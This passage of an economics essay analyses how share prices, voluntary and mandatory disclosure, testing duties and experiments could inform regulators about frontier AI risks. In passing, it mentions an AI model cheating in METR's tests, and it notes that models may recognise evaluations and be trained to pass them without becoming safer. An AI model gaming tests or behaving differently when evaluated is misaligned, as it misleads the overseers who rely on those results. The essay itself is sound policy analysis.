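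Cheaper research is not always good for society. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, in *Inefficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find that as information gets cheaper, traders spend too much on acquiring it and trade too much on what they learn. In general, no policy based only on the share price and each trader's own volume can correct both problems. Correcting both becomes possible if the authorities can verify who has acquired information. But their standard is whether traders use resources well, and a regulator worried about a dangerous model might accept some waste in return for a more informative price.

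### Dispersed knowledge and single insiders

The exact offset between disclosure and research comes from the special assumption that every trader who pays *c* learns the same thing. In Martin Hellwig's 1980 model, each trader instead has a different, imprecise signal, and the price combines these signals. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) uses a version in which traders get their signals for free and the payoff has no unlearnable part. In that version, public information makes each private signal less useful but also makes the share less risky to trade. These effects cancel, so traders respond to their signals as strongly as before.

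Disclosure then reduces uncertainty further. Suppose that the price alone reduces the variance from 100 to 50. If the developer's summary first reduces it to 70, the summary and the price together reduce it to about 41. More noise trading makes the price less informative, so without the summary, doubling the standard deviation of noise trading would leave a variance of 80 instead of 50.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1982 model, where traders choose how precise a signal to buy, disclosure again crowds out some private information. Traders buy less precise signals, so the price reveals less. If each unit of precision costs the same, though, the public still knows more than it did before the disclosure. Whether disclosure is useless therefore depends on how traders acquire information. The exact offset seems specific to Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but some crowding out is likely wherever traders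 have to pay for information.

Prices may not fully reveal even free information when different people hold different pieces of it. *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient* (Gale and Stiglitz, 1989) models farmers who each know the size of their own crop and sell some of it in advance to reduce their risk. Ideally, the advance price would reveal the total crop. But farmers with small crops may be more anxious to avoid risk, so the amount sold in advance depends on how the crop is distributed as well as on its total size. An outsider then cannot tell from the price whether the crop is large or is small and unevenly distributed. Gale and Stiglitz prove that the price reveals the total in general only if attitudes to risk take one of two special forms. Grossman and Stiglitz's model assumes one of these, constant risk aversion, so it is already a favourable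 case for prices.

In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single insider knows that large orders move the price against him, so he limits his trading. After one round of trading, the price reveals exactly half of what he knows, measured by variance, however much noise trading there is. His expected profit is half the standard deviation of the share's value times the standard deviation of noise trading. If these standard deviations are $10 and 400,000 shares, he expects to make $2 million, so he would pay $1.9 million for an evaluation. Observing the price would reduce the market's variance for the share's value from 100 to 50.

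If the developer publishes a summary that reduces the variance to 70, the insider's expected profit falls to about $1.7 million, which is less than the evaluation costs, so he no longer buys it. The price then reveals nothing, and the disclosure has left outsiders worse informed, with a variance of 70 instead of 50. If the evaluation had cost only $1 million, he would still have bought it, and the variance would have fallen to 35. So when only one or two investors could afford a serious study, a modest disclosure may do harm, and the developer would need to publish enough to make up for the research it discourages.

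### When regulators act on the price

Regulators already watch share prices. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) cites an official report on the US government's rescue of Citigroup that describes the fall in the bank's shares from about $13.99 to $3.77 in less than three weeks in November 2008. Asking the firm directly can be less reliable. To find out how much it would cost to save Anglo Irish Bank, the Irish government asked the bank's executives to estimate their losses, and recordings later showed that they had lied.

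A regulator can struggle to learn from prices because they reflect traders' predictions of what it will do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a regulator who wants to rescue a firm only if its fundamental, meaning its value without a rescue, is low enough. Suppose that the cut-off is 50 and a rescue adds 20. If traders expect a rescue, a firm with a fundamental of 45 has a price of 65, but so does a healthy firm with a fundamental of 65 and no prospect of a rescue. The regulator therefore cannot tell from a price of 65 whether to act, and the same is true of any price between 50 and 70. Bond and colleagues assume that traders know the fundamental perfectly, so better-informed traders would not solve the problem.

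If the regulator has no information of its own, no stable price exists. If it rescues firms whose price is 65, the healthy firm would be worth 85, so its price could not be 65. If it does not rescue them, the weak firm is worth only 45, so its price could not be 65 either. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

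The regulator can avoid this problem if its own estimate of the fundamental is always off by less than 10. It can then tell 45 from 65 and use the price to find the exact figure. But if its errors can be almost as large as 10, there are also equilibria in which it intervenes too often when it watches share prices, or too rarely when it watches certain kinds of debt. Watching both prices removes these mistakes. Bond and colleagues also suggest a security that pays out if the regulator intervenes, so that traders would in effect bet on the rescue separately. The regulator would still need its own inspectors, and if it relied on the market instead to save money, it would find prices harder to interpret.

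A state backstop for a frontier developer would create this problem. Suppose a government promised to pay a developer's liabilities above some limit, or traders thought it would never let the company fail. The support would be worth more as the developer's condition worsened, so the share price would hold up just when a regulator wanted a warning. Limited liability already makes shareholders care less about the worst outcomes, and a backstop would add to this effect. Banking provides some evidence of a similar effect. In a study that Bond and colleagues cite, the price of weaker banks' debt rose after examiners gave them unexpectedly poor ratings, presumably because investors expected the regulator to step in.

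A penalty or a halt may not cause the same confusion, because it lowers the firm's value. If the regulator halts work at any firm with a fundamental below 50, and the halt costs the firm 20, a fundamental of 45 gives a price of 25 and a fundamental of 65 still gives a price of 65. Each fundamental gives a different price. Bond and colleagues find the same for a regulator that sells off a failing bank's assets at a loss to shareholders.

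But this works only if the firms the regulator wants to halt are the ones with low values. A model that is dangerously good at breaking into computers may also be unusually valuable. Suppose its developer would be worth 85 without a halt, and a halt would cost the developer 20. The price is then 65, the same as for a developer with a harmless model and a value of 65. As with the rescue, the regulator can't tell the two developers apart by price.

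A government that acts on prices can also discourage traders from using what they know. In Bond and Goldstein's 2011 model, a government that uses its own information to support weak firms protects traders against some of their risk, so they trade more boldly. If the government had perfect information and offset a fifth of every change in the firm's fundamental, the fundamental's influence on the price, relative to noise, would rise by a quarter. If the government bases its support on the price instead, traders can already predict the support from the price, so they lose this protection. For moderate rescues, the government therefore does best to commit in advance to relying on prices somewhat less than it will later want to.

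The advice reverses for actions that add to a weak firm's losses, such as closing a struggling bank. Traders are then more cautious because they worry about what the government knows and may do. If the government follows the price, they worry less and the price becomes more informative. A rule for halting AI development might be one of these actions if a halt hurts shareholders and dangerous models belong to weak firms, though a regulator could hardly be confident of that.

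The two theories also give different advice about whether regulators should publish their own findings. Bond and colleagues find that publishing prevents mistaken interventions when the findings are moderately precise. Bond and Goldstein find that, for moderate rescues, publishing makes the price less informative, because traders no longer benefit from support they could not have predicted. Traders in Bond and Goldstein's model have scattered, imperfect signals, whereas those in Bond and colleagues' model already know the fundamental. Scattered signals seem closer to frontier AI, so a regulator that published its findings should probably not count on learning as much from the price afterwards. Publishing might still be right for the public's sake.

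Government action can also change what investors choose to study. Brunnermeier and co-authors model China's intervention in its financial markets and find that it can divert investors' attention entirely from fundamentals to the government's behaviour. An AI investor might similarly decide that it is more profitable to hire a former official to predict regulation than a biologist to assess a model's risks. On the other hand, Tetlock and a co-author find that linking a decision to a market price typically makes the market more liquid (easier to trade in), but they do not find that it leads to the right amount of research.

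### Where frontier AI departs from the models

Traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model know how likely each payoff is at a given price, because they have observed many past prices and payoffs. Investors in frontier AI have no such record. If Anthropic's shares fell by 10 percent, an outsider would have little basis for judging how likely it was that somebody had seen an alarming evaluation.

Traders may also disagree about what an evaluation shows, for example about how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. The no-trade theorem assumes that traders interpret evidence in the same way, so when they do not, they may trade a good deal even without noise traders. But the price then reflects both the evidence and their differing interpretations of it, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

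The model also assumes that anyone who pays *c* can do the research. In frontier AI, some of the most useful research requires access that outsiders cannot buy. A developer's employees see private results, but insider-trading law generally stops them from trading on important ones. For everyone else, those results belong to the unlearnable part of the payoff until the developer releases them. The price could therefore reveal 89 percent of the learnable part and still leave out most of what a regulator wants to know. Where outsiders can do the research, only a few investors may be able to pay for it and find people to run it. This case is closer to Kyle's single insider than to Grossman and Stiglitz's many small traders, so disclosure may end research instead of gradually reducing it.

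Finally, the theory assumes that the share pays out after one period. A trader who discovers that an AI model is dangerous may have to wait years for the harm to happen or for others to find out, and may run out of money or patience first. Meanwhile, the price moves for reasons no evaluation could predict, which adds to the unlearnable variance for a trader who may have to sell early. If this raises the unlearnable variance from 100 to 200 in the earlier example, with *ac* still at 0.2, the price leaves 98 of the 100 units of learnable variance unresolved, so it reveals only about 2 percent of what traders could have learned. A delayed product release fits the theory much better because it affects the firm's value within weeks or months. Traders therefore have more reason to pay to find out whether a safety problem will delay the next AI model than whether it will cause a disaster in five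 years.

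## Theory: when developers test and what they disclose

Developers know some things about their models that traders can't discover through research, but they can choose to publish them. A developer with good results has an obvious reason to do so. An argument from 1981 implies that developers that have already tested their models will publish mediocre and even poor results too, because outsiders would assume something worse if they kept quiet. If that were true of frontier AI, a law against lying would be enough to inform the public. But a developer may not have run the test, and a rule that forces developers to publish what they find can give them a reason not to test.

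### Why only the worst developer would stay silent

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. They can count the apples after the sale, so he cannot get away with a lie, but he can be vague. Suppose he says that a box holds at least six apples. If it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

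Suppose many developers each have a model whose safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely, and a developer's payoff equals the safety number outsiders expect its model to have. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would expect 50 from each, so those above 50 would do better to publish their numbers. Outsiders would then expect only 25 from the rest, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. Paul Milgrom worked out a game-theoretic version at about the same time.

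Unraveling requires that the developer has a result, that outsiders know it has one, and that the developer can prove the result at no cost. Outsiders must agree on which results are better and be suspicious enough to interpret silence correctly. The developer must also care about what those outsiders will pay.

Grossman admits that proof is often difficult. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world would be easy to understand but impossible to check. A frontier developer has much the same choice. It can publish hundreds of pages of evaluation results that few investors can follow, or it can say that its model is safe enough to release.

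### How bad results stay hidden

Publishing a result can be costly even after the developer has paid for the test, for example because it helps competitors. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in the early 1980s. Suppose publishing costs 10, so a developer at 20 nets 10 by publishing. If everyone below 20 stays silent, outsiders expect 10 from a silent developer, so the developer at 20 is indifferent and only those above it publish. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes at a cost of 50.

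The form of the cost matters as well as its size. If publication cost each developer a tenth of its safety score instead of a flat 10, even a developer with a score of 1 would net 0.9 by publishing, so unraveling would continue down to the weakest developers. Bad results stay hidden when publishing them costs the weakest developers more than they gain. That seems likely for AI, since an alarming result may bring lawsuits and official attention that a reassuring one would not.

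Outsiders may also not know whether a result exists. In models by Ronald Dye (1985) and by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988), a developer that has a bad result can pretend to have none. Let *q* be the probability that a developer has a result and *t* the threshold above which it publishes. Publication is free again. The threshold satisfies

(1 − *q*)(50 − *t*) = *q* × *t*²/200.

Outsiders value every silent developer at *t*. The left side is what developers without results lose because outsiders suspect them of hiding something, and the right side is what developers with bad results gain by staying silent too. The threshold is about 41 if half of developers have results, falls to about 24 if nine in ten do, and is still about 9 if 99 in 100 do. A few developers without results can therefore make it possible for many others to hide theirs. When nine in ten have results, about two-thirds of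 the silent developers are hiding one.

These obstacles reinforce each other. If half of developers have results and publication costs 10, the threshold rises to about 52, so more than half of all results stay hidden. Bad news is also easier to hide when outsiders are too trusting, as some participants in laboratory experiments are. If every developer has a result and publication is free, but half of the market assumes that a silent developer is average, the threshold is about 33 instead of 0.

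*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two main explanations by giving each firm its own disclosure cost, which outsiders cannot see. If every firm has the same cost, the model is that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, the model is Dye's, with an infinite cost representing a firm that has no result to publish. Between these cases, some firms with good news stay silent because their disclosure costs are unusually high. A firm's cost can also be negative, for instance if it would be penalized for staying silent, and it may then publish bad news.

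Bertomeu and colleagues estimated this model from 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies published earnings forecasts. Their estimates imply that a company had about a 34 percent chance of publishing a forecast if its earnings exactly matched analysts' expectations, and about a 38 percent chance if they were one standard deviation better. The estimated disclosure cost was negative about a third of the time. Silence was only weak evidence of bad news, so investors should have lowered their expectations by about 0.11 standard deviations when a company published no forecast.

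That figure does not apply directly to safety results, because everyone eventually learns a company's earnings but the public may never learn how dangerous a model was. The estimates also assume that a firm's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news, which the data cannot confirm or rule out. If dangerous results cost more to publish than reassuring ones, silence about safety is worse news than silence about earnings.

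### When nobody can read the report

Developers may publish more when outsiders understand the results less well. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) assumes that investors see a published result with random error. The error helps the weakest firms that publish, because investors partly confuse them with better ones.

The safety example shows the effect most clearly if the error is so large that outsiders learn only that a developer has published something. Suppose that only developers with safety above 20 publish, at a cost of 10. Outsiders then expect safety of 60 from those that publish and 10 from those that don't. A developer at 15 would net 50 by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it publishes too. Every other developer does the same, and outsiders learn nothing. With perfectly clear reports, a fifth of developers would stay silent,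 but outsiders would know the exact safety of the other four-fifths.

When the errors are smaller and firms' values follow a bell curve, full disclosure still happens if the cost of publishing is low enough. Above a certain cost there are two possible outcomes. In one, a higher cost leads to less disclosure. In the other, almost every firm publishes and investors treat silence as very bad news. If the cost then rises, the marginal firm needs a larger benefit from publishing to make it worthwhile. That benefit is larger when only the very worst firms stay silent, so in this outcome a higher cost goes with more disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this is one reason studies of disclosure costs have had mixed results.

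The cost of publication may be a fee that the firm pays to a certifier. If the market settles on the outcome that is cheapest for firms, and the standard deviation of the random error is above about 37 percent of that of firms' values, the certifier's profit rises with the error, up to a limit. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees might therefore have little financial reason to make its reports clearer. The number of safety reports developers publish is also a poor measure of what the public knows.

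### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far, chance has determined whether a developer has a result. Suppose instead that testing costs 5 for half of developers and 60 for the other half, perhaps because testing would delay their releases. Outsiders cannot tell which developers have the higher cost, and publishing a result is free.

Without a duty to disclose, the first half test and the second half do not. Outsiders value silent developers at about 41, as in Dye's model. A developer that tests can publish a result above 41 and hide anything lower, so it expects to earn about 59 before paying for the test. Testing is therefore worth about 17, which is more than the first half's cost of 5 but less than the second half's cost of 60. Overall, 29 percent of developers publish a result.

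Now suppose that the law requires developers to disclose any result they have, and the state can enforce it. A developer that tests earns 50 on average. A silent developer must be untested, so outsiders value it at 50 too. Testing then brings no benefit, so nobody pays for it, and the share of developers that publish falls from 29 percent to zero.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a similar paradox. When testing is free, a seller will test and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result. A duty to disclose lets them believe that he has not tested, because he would have had to disclose any result.

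A duty to disclose does not remove every reason to test, because real firms can use test results for other purposes, such as setting prices. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider firms that adjust their prices to what buyers know. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, 100 buyers value it at evenly spread amounts up to $100, and it causes each buyer expected harm of either $0 or $40, with equal probability. If buyers know that the harm is $0, the firm charges $50 and makes $2,500. If they know that it is $40, the firm charges $30 and makes $900. If they do not know, it charges $40 and makes $1,600. Testing raises the firm's average earnings from $1,600 to $1,700, so a test is worth $100 to the firm even if it must publish the result.

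But if disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe that half of firms have tested, a silent firm makes only about $1,344. Testing gives a firm an even chance of making $2,500 instead, so the test is worth about $578. Firms will therefore run a test that costs between $100 and $578 only if they can hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose gives buyers the bad results as well as the good, but voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and so to more good results.

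Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had reached a conclusion more favourable to mandatory disclosure, at least for sellers, because voluntary disclosure makes them test too much. In the safety example, developers that test gain about 9 on average before paying for the test, but developers that do not test lose the same amount, so the tests only transfer money between developers. If a test also helped developers improve their models, raising safety by 8 on average at a cost of 5, they would run it even under a duty to disclose.

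The two conclusions seem to differ because of who benefits from the test. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the test is worth up to $200 to society but only $100 to a firm that must disclose the results, because some of the benefit goes to buyers. Such a firm may therefore test too little. The problem should be worse for frontier AI, where much of the benefit of finding a danger would go to people who buy nothing from the developer.

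### Suspicions, penalties and the choice of test

Developers usually have some idea of what a test will find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better. Suppose half of developers expect a safety score of 70 and half expect 30, and each earns an amount equal to the score outsiders expect of it. Testing costs 5, and developers must publish what they find. The confident developers test because they would rather earn 65 on average than have outsiders confuse them with the rest. The worried developers don't, because testing would lower their expected earnings from 30 to 25. Outsiders can guess that an untested model is worse than average, but nobody finds out what is wrong with it.

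Heavier penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if he is caught hiding what he knew. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increase, probably because buyers who expect compensation pay more for an asset whose value has not been disclosed. Suppose in the safety example that half of developers have results, and that buyers on average recover half of what they overpaid because a developer hid its result. The threshold for publishing then rises from about 41 to about 45. A fine paid to the state instead of the buyers would not have this effect.

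*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) shows that liability for hiding bad news can also reduce disclosure of good news. If firms reveal bad news to avoid lawsuits, investors worry less about silence, so firms with good news have less need to publish it. Marinovic and Varas still find that stricter law can be an efficient way to inform investors. Accepting less good news to get more bad news seems reasonable for safety results, since outsiders usually gain more from learning that a model is dangerous than from learning that another is harmless.

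A duty to test avoids the main problem with a duty to disclose. If every developer must run a particular test, none can claim to have no result, so unraveling can start again even if publication is voluntary. Requiring developers only to announce which tests they have run would make silence about those results equally suspicious. But if the tests themselves remain voluntary, developers would have less reason to run them, as under a duty to disclose, because they could no longer hide a bad result by keeping the test secret.

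The regulator also has to know which test to require. Polinsky and Shavell mention US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to a 30-minute flame but not for poisonous smoke. Rules about frontier models could go out of date much faster than these. Also, a developer that had to test for biological risk would much prefer a written quiz to a $1.9 million laboratory trial.

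A developer that can choose among tests can also repeat one until it gets the answer it wants. In the invented test from earlier, a single clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent. If the developer could run three independent tests and publish one clean result, the chance falls only to about 6.8 percent. With ten tests it falls only to about 9.7 percent, so the published result is almost uninformative. If outsiders know that the developer ran exactly three tests and published only one clean result, however, they can infer that the other two raised alarms, which puts the chance of danger at about 64 percent. A public list of tests, drawn up before anyone runs them, could therefore be more useful than a longer report on the tests that went well.

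*Test Design* gives an everyday example of the same behaviour. A PhD student submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job, and mentions the journal's response to employers if it is encouraging. An earlier version, *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), predicts that sellers who choose their own tests will mostly use simple pass/fail ones. In the safety example, results above 41 average about 71. A developer would earn as much on average from a certificate showing only "above 41" as from one giving the exact score, and the simpler certificate would probably be cheaper. Outsiders then couldn't tell a model that scored 42 from one that scored 99. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a regulator could improve the information and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass, because a pass would mean more and fewer sellers would pay to attempt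 it.

### Four rules compared

The table shows what happens under four rules in the example where testing costs 5 for half of developers and 60 for the rest. It assumes that the state can enforce each rule, that tests are exact, and that developers have no other use for the results.

| Rule | Who tests | What the public sees | Average cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The half with cheap tests | Results above 41, from 29% of developers | 2.5 |
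| Disclose if known | Nobody | Nothing | 0 |
| Test and disclose | Everybody | Every result | 32.5 |
| Test and report in confidence | Everybody | Nothing, if developers may not publish | 32.5 |

The second rule looks worse here than it would in practice, because real developers also test to improve their products and avoid lawsuits. It is also hard to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can use subpoenas and sworn testimony to find out whether a firm has a test result. They doubt that a private auditor could certify that a firm never ran a test, which is why an honest firm that has not tested cannot prove it when disclosure is voluntary.

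The third rule gives the public the most information but costs 13 times as much as the first. Whether it is worth the money depends on what people do with the results. It probably isn't if the results only move share prices, but even an expensive test may be worth the money if its result would stop the release of a model that could kill people.

Under the fourth rule, a regulator sees everything and can act on it, but the public has to trust the regulator. Confidentiality is also hard to maintain. Everyone knows that each developer has a result, so the developers with the best results will want to announce them, which starts the unraveling. To prevent this, the regulator would have to forbid developers to publish even good results.

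### When publishing results does harm

A regulator might want to keep test results confidential because releasing them early can prevent developers from sharing risk. This is the Hirshleifer effect, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. Suppose that one of ten developers will face a $10 billion claim and nobody knows which. They can agree to pay $1 billion each into a pool that covers it. If a published test identifies that developer before they sign, the other nine refuse to join, and it has to pay the $10 billion alone. The total loss is the same, but before the test each developer faces a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion instead of a certain loss of $1 billion. If they dislike risk, all ten would prefer at that point that nobody run the test.

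This pool would fail even if the results were kept from the public, as long as each developer knew its own results, because the nine with clean results would still refuse to join. The pool could work only if developers signed before they tested, or if the insurer offered cover that lasted through several rounds of testing.

The example also assumes that the claim is unavoidable. Suppose the unlucky developer could fix its model for $2 billion once it knew about the problem. Each developer would then face a 10 percent chance of paying $2 billion, or $200 million on average. Unless it was extremely risk-averse, a developer would much prefer that to paying $1 billion for certain. When a test makes prevention possible, losing insurance is usually a weak reason not to run it.

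Banking regulators face a similar problem with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe downturn. Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modelled a regulator who knows how strong each bank is and decides how much to reveal. Suppose, for example, that three banks each need $100 million to stay in business and can raise it only by selling assets, which are worth $140 million, $100 million and $60 million respectively. If the regulator says nothing, buyers will pay the average of $100 million for each bank's assets, and all three banks survive. If it publishes the values, the third bank can raise only $60 million and fails.

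In bad times, silence can be worse than disclosure. Suppose the three banks' assets are worth $120 million, $90 million and $60 million. The average is $90 million, so none of the banks can raise enough if the regulator says nothing. Full disclosure saves only the first. But if the regulator announces that the first two have passed, without saying which is stronger, buyers will pay $105 million for the assets of either, and both survive. A vague pass can therefore save more banks than either silence or exact figures. Goldstein and Leitner found that the best policy can be a simple cut-off like this one, but is sometimes more complicated.

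Goldstein and Haresh Sapra reviewed the wider case for and against publishing stress-test results. They argued that disclosure can improve market discipline, since investors and creditors can charge weak banks more, but it also has several drawbacks. One is the Hirshleifer effect. Banks may also make poor decisions to look good in the test, and investors may overreact to published results because each worries about what the others will do. Finally, disclosure may discourage traders from doing their own research, so the regulator can learn less from prices.

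The second of these drawbacks applies strongly to frontier AI. A developer that knows which test results will become public can train its model to do well on them without making it safer, and this is even easier if the model recognises the test. The danger of overreaction is probably smaller than in banking. A bank's depositors rush to withdraw because the last in line may get nothing, but an AI model's customers do not usually lose money when other customers leave.

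A vague pass is also harder to justify for AI. In Goldstein and Leitner, the regulator helps a weak bank by letting buyers overpay for its assets, which may be worthwhile if the bank's failure would hurt everyone else. A regulator that gave a dangerous AI model the same grade as a safe one would help the developer but leave everyone else exposed to the danger. There may still be good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they don't justify hiding that a model failed.

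### Harm to people outside the market

The largest difference between these models and frontier AI is who suffers the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a dangerous product hurts the people who buy it, so they pay less when they learn of the danger. A customer who uses an AI model to write software may not care that somebody else could use the same model to attack a hospital.

Suppose the market rewards a developer for only a fifth of each point of safety, because the rest of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers or investors. If every developer has a result and publication costs 10, the threshold for publishing rises from 20 to 100. Even a developer with a perfect score would gain only 10 from publishing, just enough to cover the cost, so in effect nobody publishes. Developers also have less reason to test. When outsiders cannot tell who has tested and publication is free,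 the option to test and hide bad results is worth at most about 3.4 to a developer, down from about 17. The cheaper tests cost 5, so nobody tests even without a duty to disclose.

The argument that a duty to disclose discourages testing is weaker where most of the harm would fall on third parties, because the market gives developers little reason to test voluntarily. However, a developer may still test because its staff are worried or because it wants to avoid a scandal, and a duty to disclose could discourage that. If an alarming result would also lead a regulator to delay the model's release, the developer may prefer not to know. A duty to disclose therefore seems much safer when developers also have a duty to test.

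Liability can make a developer care about third parties. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure are equivalent under this rule, because buyers know they will receive full compensation and the firm has its own reasons to learn about the danger. Under negligence, a firm that takes the legally required care pays nothing, so victims still bear the loss and disclosure still matters. But strict liability works fully only if the firm can pay, and under limited liability victims bear any damage beyond the firm's value.

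The same limit applies to warranties, which Grossman suggests as a substitute when a seller cannot prove a product's quality. Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to a buyer if it works and $5,000 if it breaks down. A warranty that pays $15,000 after a breakdown makes the buyer equally well off either way, so he need not know how reliable the car is. A seller who offers less gives buyers reason to suspect that he expects to pay out often. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if its model deletes their data. But even a developer with a very safe model could not credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, so outsiders could learn little from the absence of such a promise.

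Finally, outsiders may disagree about which results are good. In Grossman's model, unraveling occurs for the qualities buyers will pay for. If customers want a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, developers will publish strong results on that skill, and customers will take silence as a sign that a model is weak. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would rank those results in the opposite order. It might learn a lot about dangerous capabilities, because developers would advertise them, but much less about whether the safeguards on them work, unless customers would pay for safeguards too.

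## Experiments on disclosure, scepticism and auditors' pay

The unraveling argument depends on outsiders treating silence as bad news, but many people in laboratory experiments do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender has some information and a receiver must act without it if the sender stays silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, even though the setting should have favoured disclosure because the sender always had something to disclose.

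Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and were closely related to how much the senders withheld. Withholding therefore looks more like a sensible response to receivers' trust than a mistake. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

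An invented example shows why feedback could matter so much. Suppose the sender knows a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The silent senders' numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess too high by 1 on average. If receivers learn the true number after each round, they will eventually lower their guess to 1.5. Senders with a 2 then earn more by disclosing it, which leaves only the 1s silent, and receivers learn to guess 1. Without feedback, nothing corrects the original guess, and senders with a 2 can stay silent.

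### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

A law could require developers to publish a score, so that outsiders would not have to guess what a developer's silence means. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use such scores when some AI systems are "lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for bad products that buyers cannot tell from good ones. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake.

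For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and lemons were right 15 percent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Participants saw a new set of systems each time, so they couldn't find a good one and keep using it. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

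Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. One smaller group, which always faced nine lemons, saw a score for data quality as well, and the two scores together identified the good system with certainty. From these figures, we can calculate how often a delegated answer would be right if participants used the available information as well as possible:

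| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 90% |

Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time. A typical participant should therefore always delegate when there are three lemons. With six, they should delegate only if the accuracy scores are visible, and with nine, only if both scores are visible.

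People's behaviour was much less clear-cut. Participants who saw either names or accuracy scores delegated about 60 percent of decisions when there were three lemons, 48 percent when there were six and 33 percent when there were nine. The accuracy scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Out of every ten decisions, participants with the scores got about 1.2 more right than those without when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons the gain was only about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

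Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively when lemons were common. They report that participants with accuracy scores chose lemons 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were lemons, and 55 points too often when nine were. The second figure can't be right, because with nine lemons, the high scores belong to one good system and three lemons, so even a participant who always picks a high score gets a lemon 75 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues seem to have used a benchmark of 30 percent, the share of all ten systems that are high-scoring lemons. Against the correct benchmarks, participants chose lemons only about 2 points too often with six lemons and about 10 points too often with nine.

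People seem to have read the scores fairly well, but the scores meant little when nearly every system was bad. A system with a high score has a 7 in 8 chance of being good when there are three lemons, but only a 1 in 4 chance when there are nine. A developer's good test result is likewise weaker evidence of safety when dangerous models are common.

Participants departed from theory more seriously when they had full information. They could see which system was right 90 percent of the time, yet delegated only 58 percent of decisions to it. This cost them an average of 147 coins, the equivalent of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons, including overconfidence and a wish to stay in control. Even so, participants who saw both scores answered about three more questions in ten correctly than those who saw only names.

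Feedback helped less than Jin and colleagues' results might suggest. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were lemons hardly improved. They overestimated the number when it was three and underestimated it when it was six or nine. A wrong answer does not prove that a system is a lemon, and participants who answered a question themselves learned nothing about the systems from it.

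The experiment had no real sellers and the price of using a system never changed, so it cannot show whether good developers would leave a market full of lemons, as Akerlof's theory predicts, or whether they would publish their scores voluntarily. Participants also knew how often a lemon would have a high accuracy score, whereas nobody knows the equivalent figure for a safety evaluation of a frontier model.

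### Buying information in a laboratory market

Erlei and colleagues' participants could not learn from one another, whereas traders can learn from the price. Suppose an asset will pay one of three amounts. Half the traders know it will not pay the lowest amount, and the other half know it will not pay the highest. No trader alone knows that it will pay the middle amount, but the price should settle there if the market combines what they know.

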